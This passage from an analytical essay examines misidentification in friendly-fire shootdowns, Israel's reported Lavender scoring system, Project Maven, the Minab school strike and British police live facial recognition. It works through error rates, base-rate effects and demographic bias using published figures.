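If a fighter did shoot down the F-15Es, it is hard to see how its pilot could have misidentified them. The usual procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, to go and look. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, but nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' equipment was on and working. The former pilot thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show an attack close enough for the pilot to have recognised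 the jet by eye. The article raises the possibility that the pilot attacked deliberately, which would mean this was not a misidentification. But the footage was unverified, and Central Command has called the shootdowns a mistake.

On 17 June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait below 50 feet, without using their radios, and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es.

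This is possible, since Central Command itself mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. It would also help explain why a Kuwaiti pilot might expect to meet an enemy fighter and not just drones. But the Iranian pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit, and they could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot was thinking. The dates also conflict, unless someone was using the American date. Binnie puts the raid on the second day of the war, but the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of the third, Kuwaiti time.

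The official investigation has not publicly settled any of this. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the causes of the misidentification were still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses. One other F-15E was destroyed over Iran, so friendly fire accounted for three of the four losses, or 75 percent. That share is startling, but it is a poor estimate of how often air defences make mistakes. If one pilot shot down all three jets, the losses may all have resulted from the same mistaken belief.

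### What the incidents have in common

Both incidents happened soon after real drone or missile attacks, while friendly aircraft were flying through the same airspace as the threats, and the defenders had good reason to fear waiting. Identification was plainly uncertain on the *Gettysburg* and presumably also in Kuwait, though nobody outside the investigation knows what the shooter there saw or which checks he made.

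The same conditions recurred on 4 December 2026, when an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the incident believed the attacker was also an F-16. If so, neither poor coordination between allies nor different equipment can explain the shootdown. The full investigation is still under way.

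Better equipment has not stopped crews from shooting down friendly aircraft. It may well have made these shootdowns rarer, but nobody has published a count of the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

### The part automation played

People aboard the *Gettysburg* decided to fire. According to the published findings, software failed to identify friendly aircraft as friendly, and the crew mistook the unknown contacts for missiles. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the software falsely labeled the aircraft as missiles. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators blamed the *Gettysburg* crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This is close to automation bias, except that the crew seems to have relied more on the absence of a friendly label than on a false hostile one.

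An autonomous system might have done better if it had received the information scattered among the lawyer, the operators and the aircrew, and a change of watch would not have affected it. But a system connected only to the cruiser's displays would have had the same unknown contacts, and it could not have used a shouted "Stop shooting at us" unless someone had given it a way to.

There is no public evidence that automated identification, let alone AI, caused the Kuwaiti shootdowns. A commentary in New Lines Magazine linked them to the dangers of AI in war but conceded that the cause might not be known soon. If the press reports are right, a pilot chose the targets, and the automation known to be involved was heat-seeking missile guidance, which has been in use for decades.

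## Lavender, Project Maven and the Minab school strike

The crews in the Patriot batteries and on the *Gettysburg* had at most a few minutes to judge something coming towards them. Militaries use much of their software earlier, when analysts look for targets and list them. In Gaza, Somalia and Iran, software found or processed targets, or reportedly did, and people approved the strikes. These are therefore decision-support systems, but an autonomous weapon could use the same lists and recognition programs.

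These systems can go wrong in different ways. Software that searches drone video may misclassify an object, such as by mistaking a farm truck for a rocket launcher. Software that rates people may identify a man correctly but wrongly label him a fighter. A missile may hit the building its planners chose, but the building is a school that someone listed years ago as part of a naval base.

### How Lavender reportedly scored people

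Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

By their account, developers gave Lavender data on people whom the army already knew to be in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The program learned which features those people shared, such as changing phones every few months or belonging to a chat group with a known militant. It then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a target, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 people. Other software tracked them and alerted officers when one entered his home, where the air force often bombed him.

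Many people who are not militants resemble them on such features, including, according to the officers, police, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters and men who share a fighter's name. One officer who had worked with the developers said that the training data included civil defence workers because the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. A program trained on those examples would learn to give civil defence workers high scores.

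### What the 10 percent measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man.

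The 10 percent is the share of marked people who were not militants, so it resembles a per-engagement error rate and already reflects how rare militants are in the population. On a list of 37,000 it implies about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The per-encounter rate would look far better:

**3,700 / (2,300,000 − 33,300) = 0.16 percent**

Sampling error is the smallest problem with the 10 percent figure. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate for the list was probably between 7 and 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

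A bigger problem is that the checkers compared the names with the army's own intelligence, and presumably used the army's own definition of a Hamas operative. If that definition included civil defence workers, they would have counted a rescue worker on the list as a correct result. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left, is an operative. The answer matters a great deal under the law of war, because affiliation alone doesn't make a person a lawful target.

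The officers also said that the army kept changing how broadly it defined an operative. The sample could only measure accuracy at the threshold then in use. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker scores, who will normally be misidentified more often than those already on the list. If the 20,000 highest-scoring people were 95 percent right and the next 17,000 were 80 percent right, the whole list would be wrong about 4,400 times. That is 12 percent, close to the figure the army accepted, even though one in five of the later additions would be a mistake.

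One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger, and the air force bombed whoever now carried it. If the staff had checked only whether the name belonged to a militant, they would have scored such a case as correct.

The 20-second review could have caught very few of Lavender's errors, because a reviewer who checks only that the target is male removes women marked by mistake but none of the wrongly marked men. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

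The 10 percent error rate also excludes relatives and others killed in the house with a correctly labelled man. According to +972's sources, the army in the first weeks permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military denies using AI to pick out terrorists or predict who is one, the Washington Times (2024) reports. The military told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes it as saying that this "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Analysts have orders to examine each target independently.

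Much of this could be true even if +972's account is accurate. A database can hold a score for each person, and a list of suspects becomes a list of targets when officers treat it as one, as the six officers said they did. An army can also order independent checks that people in a hurry don't make.

The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. +972 obtained slides from the lecture. He described a program that learned from known militants and ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants, though he too stressed that people made the decisions.

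Nobody outside the military can check the numbers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it did not measure an error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The 10 percent figure comes from an anonymous, second-hand account of an unpublished internal check. It is plausible, but probably too low if "error" means killing someone who was not a fighter.

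### Project Maven and object detection

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to search drone video, because analysts had far more than they could watch. Google was the first big technology partner and left in 2018 after protests. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) distinguishes the detection programs from Maven Smart System, though both are now called Maven. Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that combines drone, radar, satellite and text data so that officers can plan strikes on one screen.

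To train an object detector, annotators draw and label boxes around vehicles, buildings and people in many thousands of images. A neural network learns from these examples to draw its own boxes on new video frames, giving each one a label and a score. The display shows the boxes that score above a threshold. A label such as "vehicle" doesn't indicate who is inside or what they intend.

In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as three farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released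 the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then decided that it was hostile, much as the strike cell in Kabul decided that an aid worker was a bomber. An accuracy test for object detection would have counted this detection as a success.

### How accurate Maven was

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The first models were less accurate. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, puts their accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent.

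All of these figures are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Nobody seems to have published a newer comparison between Maven and analysts. The closest thing to a recent figure is the impression of Matviyuk, a drone developer in Ukraine, who was not talking about Maven. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

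Even in 2024 the comparison was hard to interpret, because "accuracy" could mean the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its labels that were right. For deciding whom to attack, the second is the more important. If the figures were shares of objects found, a program worse than people could still be useful beside them. Suppose that analysts miss 16 percent of objects, Maven misses 40 percent, and the misses are unrelated. Together they miss:

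**0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4 percent**

If the analysts' and the software's misses were independent, together they would find nearly 94 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for analysts alone. The real gain would be smaller, because fog and camouflage hide objects from both. Combining them also produces more false alarms, which somebody has to reject. A weapon that used only the software would find 60 percent, or 30 percent in snow.

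### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis, which The Intercept and Airwars published in November 2026, tries to assess Maven's effect on civilians. According to Manson, Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Its first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Airwars had long collected local reports of American strikes there, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

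| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while strikes more than doubled. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

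The rise from one strike in seven (roughly 9 of 64) to one in five (a little over 30 of 153) could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 20% of the time.

The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed in 2017, when President Trump declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used more private contractors. The surge in strikes began that spring, months before Maven arrived.

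The "before" period therefore mixes more than a year under the strict rules with about eight months under the loose ones. It would be better to compare those eight months with 2018, when the rules were similar and Maven was in use, though the numbers would be very small. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't would be better still, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

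The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign in incidents that it grades as confirmed or fairly well supported, while the US military accepts five. Shabibi's analysis covers four years and includes at least 104 deaths, more than the lower end of that range, so it probably includes some weaker reports. A civilian death is also not necessarily the result of misidentification, because a missile that kills the intended militant may kill his neighbours too.

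Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, and it is a problem for anyone who advertises such software as protecting civilians, as Palantir did when it told The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting them. There is also no good evidence from Somalia that Maven increased the risk per strike. It may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

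### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile, and probably two, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, with more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

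The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been part of that base. Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

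Later reports described how the data stayed wrong for so long. They rely on unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not released its findings, despite demands from members of Congress (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Years before the strike | US intelligence lists the site as military. |
| 2013–2016 | A new wall separates the building from the base. |
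| 2018 | Satellite images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the change and records it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. |
| Before the strike | Warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform say that intelligence on possible targets in Iran is badly out of date. Senior commanders approve strikes anyway. |
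| 28 February 2026 | The missile hits the school. |

The reports of a lost note and of ignored warnings can both be right. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says that the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note. According to CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, commanders were warned about the age of the intelligence and told to look again, but went ahead for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If a large part of the list carried the same warning, nobody could have used it to identify which entry had become a school. Rechecking all the entries with that warning would have identified the school, but would have meant a slower start.

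### Was AI involved?

The US military used AI in the campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

There is no public evidence that Claude or any other program proposed the school as a target, or that image recognition mistook it for something military. The strike can be explained without either, because the site was already on a list. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. Central Command declined to comment on AI for a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted.

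A Bloomberg investigation in September cited officials who had taken part in the internal review and who said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings, these staff had expected the platform to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

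If the officials are right, this was automation bias without any wrong output from the machine. The staff took the absence of a flag as a sign that a person or the system had checked. The crew of the *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake when it treated the lack of a friendly reply as informative even though the equipment was faulty. In the Iranian case, it isn't clear that the platform even had a working version of the function the staff relied on.

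Erfan (2026) summarises the same investigation, but its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts more of the blame on AI than the article does. Overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts, including cuts to the office that worked on protecting civilians.

The software's speed may also have mattered. If planners can process ten times as many targets with the same number of people, each entry gets a tenth of the attention unless someone deliberately slows the process down. Lawfare argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely, and critics made a similar point at a congressional hearing in September. The argument is reasonable, but a slower campaign might not have spared this school, because the entry had been wrong for about ten years and people working at the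 old pace hadn't corrected it.

### When the list is wrong

The missile at Minab apparently landed where its planners aimed it, so a weapons test would have counted it as a hit. A better camera or tank detector would not have changed the outcome.

Errors of this kind build up over time. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites, and each year about one of them changes from military to civilian use without anyone updating its entry. After ten years, about ten entries are wrong. A weapon that recognises every listed building perfectly would still destroy all ten. Rechecking every entry once a year would keep the number at about one.

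The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. If the one school known to be among them were the only error, the error rate would be about 0.008 percent. The true rate could be much higher. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that news organisations documented the destruction of other civilian facilities, although the White House called every target legitimate. No outsider has gone through the list. The rate also counts a strike on a school full of children as one error, the same as a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse.

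Software could help by comparing old and new satellite images across thousands of sites and flagging those that have changed. Semafor's report says that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance at Minab, but that a reviewer had to compare old pictures with new ones to notice. Automatic flagging would probably have worked there, provided that the flag reached the people approving strikes and they did not disregard it as they did the warnings about age. Detecting the change was not enough by itself, since an analyst had already spotted it in 2019.

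An autonomous weapon working from the same list would have had the same false entry. If it identified its target by comparing the camera view with a recent stored picture of the building, the two would have matched, because it was the building on the list. To call off the attack, the weapon would have needed to recognise signs of civilian use, such as painted walls or children in a yard, and to have a rule that treated those signs as a reason to stop. A football pitch alone would not have been enough, since military bases have them too. Maven's published accuracy figures don't show how well a machine would recognise such signs, because finding vehicles in drone video is a different task.

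## Police face recognition on British streets

Lavender reportedly chose people from data about their behaviour, but a weapon could also search for a listed person's face. British police already run such searches with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Officers then stop the people the system flags.

Police forces publish how many faces their cameras scanned, so anyone can calculate an error rate per person scanned. No army has released the data needed for that calculation. Scientists have also tested how often the software misses someone on the watchlist by sending volunteers past the cameras.

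### From a face to an alert

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, points its cameras at a specific area and streams the images to a computer as people walk through. Software searches each video frame for faces and discards those that are too small or turned too far from the camera. A neural network converts each remaining face into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs so that two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not.

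The software compares the template with that of every photograph on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. One common score treats the two templates as vectors, a and b, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

**Similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

If the highest score on the watchlist is above the threshold, the system sends an alert with both pictures, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. Vendors scale their scores differently, so a threshold of 0.64 in one product can't be compared directly with 0.8 in another.

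Each photograph added to the watchlist increases the chance that a passer-by is wrongly matched. If q is the chance of a false match with any one photograph, the chance of a false alert from a list of N photographs is about N × q, as long as that product is small. A list ten times longer gives roughly ten times as many false alerts.

The best-known laboratory tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs developers' programs on millions of photographs. In its 2018 tests the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014, and the leading programs have improved since. The Metropolitan Police says it knew its algorithm was good because of NIST's testing. But NIST mostly uses mugshots and visa and border photographs, for which people generally stand still and face the camera, while people on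 a street look sideways, wear sunglasses and walk behind one another.

### The early trials

South Wales Police used live face recognition at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017. According to the force, the system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297, or about 93 percent, were false. Newspapers reported the figure as 92 percent. About 170,000 people came to the city for the match. If each of them had passed a camera once, about one in 74 would have set off a false alert. The force partly blamed low-quality watchlist photographs from other organisations.

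London's figures in early 2020 looked almost as bad. The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week* reports that the system at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of which (87.5 percent) were wrong. But that is about one false alert per 1,200 faces, so the software correctly raised no alert for more than 99.9 percent of the people who walked past.

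### The National Physical Laboratory's test

Neither trial could show how many wanted people had walked past unnoticed, because measuring that requires knowing who is in the crowd. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, arranged such a test in the summer of 2022.

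NPL recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, most of them film extras and some police cadets. On five days they mixed with the crowds at real police deployments in London and Cardiff. About 132,000 other people passed these deployments. The volunteers walked through the cameras' view about 4,000 times in all and had a barcode scanned after each pass.

The volunteers were not on the police watchlist that day because alerts about them would have disrupted the operation. NPL later replayed the video against its own watchlists. It counted a miss when the system failed to recognise a volunteer whose photograph was on the list, and a false positive when the system matched a volunteer after the volunteers' photographs had been removed. The list also held about 178,000 police custody photographs. The Metropolitan Police had never used a list as large as 10,000, but the larger list produced enough errors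 to count, and NPL scaled the results down.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, 178,000 photographs | Estimate for 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% of passes | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Too few to estimate |

NPL's headline result at the default threshold of 0.60 was an 89 percent hit rate with one false alert per 6,000 faces, which is better than the result in the table. The testers got this by loosening the settings that decide which faces are good enough to compare. This also raised false positives from ten to twelve. Police can adjust those settings too, but in normal use they don't have a record of the correct answers to guide them.

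The test was easier than police work in some ways. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were new and of high quality, while a police photograph may be years old. NPL had also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. But the testers used compressed video, which may have lowered the hit rate.

Street conditions made recognition harder. NPL also photographed the same volunteers with a police-style phone and ran about 1,140 of those pictures through the same matching software. A threshold of 0.66 would have recognised the volunteer in all but five, and the only false matches would have been between a pair of identical twins. On the street, the software missed about one pass in five even at 0.64, a lower threshold that accepts matches more easily.

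The false-positive results are less certain than they would be with 4,000 independent passes. The twelve false positives came from only seven people, because someone who resembles a person on the list tends to resemble them on every walk. The effective sample is therefore closer to 400 people. If there are no false positives in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). For 405 people and a list of 178,000, that upper limit is 0.74 percent, which scales to one in 2,400 for a list of 10,000. The test therefore couldn't prove that false alerts at 0.64 are extremely rare, although later police figures suggest they are.

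A second product, Corsight's Apollo 4, did about equally well on the same video. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a hit rate of 89 percent and one false alert per 5,700 faces. Those figures are for a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts. At a threshold of 63, there were no false alerts and the hit rate was 83 percent.

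### Why 92 percent and one in thousands can both be right

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system has a hit rate of 90 percent and gives one false alert per 6,000 faces. It will find nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 17 others (99,990 / 6,000). Because of the same base-rate effect, 17 of the 26 alerts, or 65 percent, are wrong, although the system wrongly flagged only 0.017 percent of the people not on the watchlist.

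Hit rates and false alert rates for the same crowd would vary greatly with the software and its settings. For earlier versions of the software, NPL quotes a hit rate of about 72 percent and one false alert per 1,000 faces.

| Version or setting | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier software | 100 | 7 | 93% |
| Default threshold, 0.60 (figures from the example) | 17 | 9 | 65% |
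| Threshold 0.62 | 4 | 8 | 33% |

A system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand can also be wrong in more than nine alerts out of ten. At Oxford Circus in 2020, about one face in 1,000 was wrongly flagged. In its guidance, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, expects false alerts to stay below that rate in most operations, so a force could meet the standard while most of its alerts were wrong.

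A vendor could make the error rate look even lower by counting comparisons instead of passes. In NPL's headline test, the software made 12 false matches in 4,000 passes, and in each pass it compared a face with 178,000 photographs. That is about one error per 59 million comparisons. An officer can judge how much to trust an alert only from the share of alerts that are wrong.

### The newest London totals

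The Metropolitan Police now typically uses a threshold of 0.64. Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026, usually with a watchlist of 17,000 to 19,000 photographs. The 295 deployments add up to:

- about 4.65 million faces seen
- 2,878 alerts
- 17 false alerts.

There was one false alert per 273,000 faces, and 0.6 percent of alerts were false. The rates were similar the year before. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces. The South East Londoner reports that 0.56 percent of alerts were false in 2025, compared with 87.5 percent in 2020.

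The stricter threshold probably explains much of the improvement. At NPL's headline rate for a threshold of 0.60, adjusted for a list of 18,000, there would have been about 1,400 false alerts in 2026 instead of 17. However, the number of faces is an estimate and may count some people more than once.

The count of false alerts also depends on how the force classifies doubtful cases. It lists about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If all of them were wrong, about 2 percent of alerts would be false. A few rows also contain obvious clerical errors, such as one with three alerts and three arrests but no true alerts. Even allowing for these problems, the results are far better than in 2017 or 2020.

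The totals don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. If the hit rate was 79 percent, as in the test at 0.64, about 3,620 wanted people walked past and the cameras missed about 760 of them. The number missed could be higher, because people who know they are wanted have a reason to look away.

These figures also imply that about one passer-by in 1,300 was on the list, nearly eight times the proportion in the worked example. The force mostly sends its cameras to what it calls crime hotspots. If only one passer-by in 10,000 had been on the list, the same false-alert rate would have made about 4 percent of alerts false.

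British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, tested face recognition at London stations, where hardly anyone on the watchlist turned up. By June 2026 the trial had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). This meant that 100% of the alerts were wrong, even though the system's error rate per face was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's. By September the trial had scanned over 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

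A correct match also doesn't mean that the person needed to be stopped, though a face-recognition test would still count it as a success. At eight deployments around Notting Hill over the August 2026 bank holiday weekend, cameras scanned about 293,000 faces and gave 221 alerts, only one of them false. Officers made 129 arrests, but they took no action after about 76 of the alerts, or a third. The published record doesn't give the reasons. Perhaps some people had already dealt with the matter they were listed for.

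### Who gets the false alerts

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The most striking British figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports a test commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The test evaluated a Cognitec program that police use with the Police National Database. Officers give the program a photograph of an unknown person, rather than live video, and it returns the most similar faces in the database.

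NPL searched about 180,000 police photographs for the faces of its volunteers. Without a threshold, the program ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then removed each volunteer's own photograph, so any match above the threshold had to be false.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
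| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Asian volunteers was 100 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is imprecise because the white rate appears to reflect only one falsely matched volunteer, since its standard error is as large as the rate itself. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between white volunteers and the other two groups.

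Raising the threshold can shrink or widen the gap, depending on how it is measured. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the difference between Black and white volunteers fell from about 39 percentage points to 5.5, while the ratio between them rose from about 4 to more than 130. This would be expected if the two groups' scores formed similar bell curves, with one slightly higher than the other, because a small shift makes a large proportional difference far out in the tail. A higher threshold is better for reducing the number of innocent people flagged, but it usually makes the ratio worse until the errors disappear altogether.

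At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappeared in this test, but the program missed people in some groups more often than others. It recognised 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

The false-positive rate also varied by sex and age. At 0.80, it was 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men, a gap largely due to the high rate for Black women. The rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, and Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women. Volunteers aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 5.2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for those over 41.

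NIST had found similar differences in 2019. In tests that compared pairs of photographs, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, although the gap varied widely between programs.

Both live systems also made more errors with Black faces at low thresholds. With the police's NEC software set to 0.56, 22 Black volunteers had false matches, compared with eight Asian and three white ones, although white volunteers were the largest group. Corsight's system at a threshold of 40 had false-positive rates of 7.0 percent for Black volunteers, 3.3 percent for Asian and 0.3 percent for white ones. (These rates are for the very large test watchlists.)

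At the higher thresholds that police normally use, NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts and classed both systems as equitable. This is limited evidence of equity, because Corsight's false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from just three people, two Black and one Asian. With so few people affected, the test could have detected only a very large gap.

The two sides in the British debate interpreted such results differently. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) argued that the 2023 test had confirmed significant race and sex biases, which settings could reduce but not eliminate. After the Cognitec test, the Home Office wrote that police were confident in their training and human checks, though it also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The two sides largely agree on the measurements. A high threshold can make false alerts so rare that the bias affects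 very few people, even though the software remains biased.

Few people are affected in London, but the racial pattern may be the same. In the year to September 2025, eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

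But ten cases can be enough if the imbalance is large. Eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about 5 percent of the time if half the people passing the cameras were Black, and about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The force's statement is therefore hard to accept unless around half the people passing its cameras were Black, or it was making a different comparison. The watchlist could also explain part of the imbalance, because false matches are usually between people of the same ethnicity and sex. A list with many young Black men will produce more false alerts for young Black men in the crowd.

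The hit rate on the street varied less by ethnicity. In the 2023 test it was 83 percent for Black women and 90 percent for everyone else, a difference just short of statistical significance. Crowding had a clearer effect. On the busiest day, the software recognised volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres on 77 percent of passes and taller ones on 91 percent, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers.

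### When the human check fails

The Metropolitan Police says that trained officers review every alert before acting and that none of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. Police in the United States have made wrongful arrests after false matches, but those matches came from searches of stored photographs rather than live cameras.

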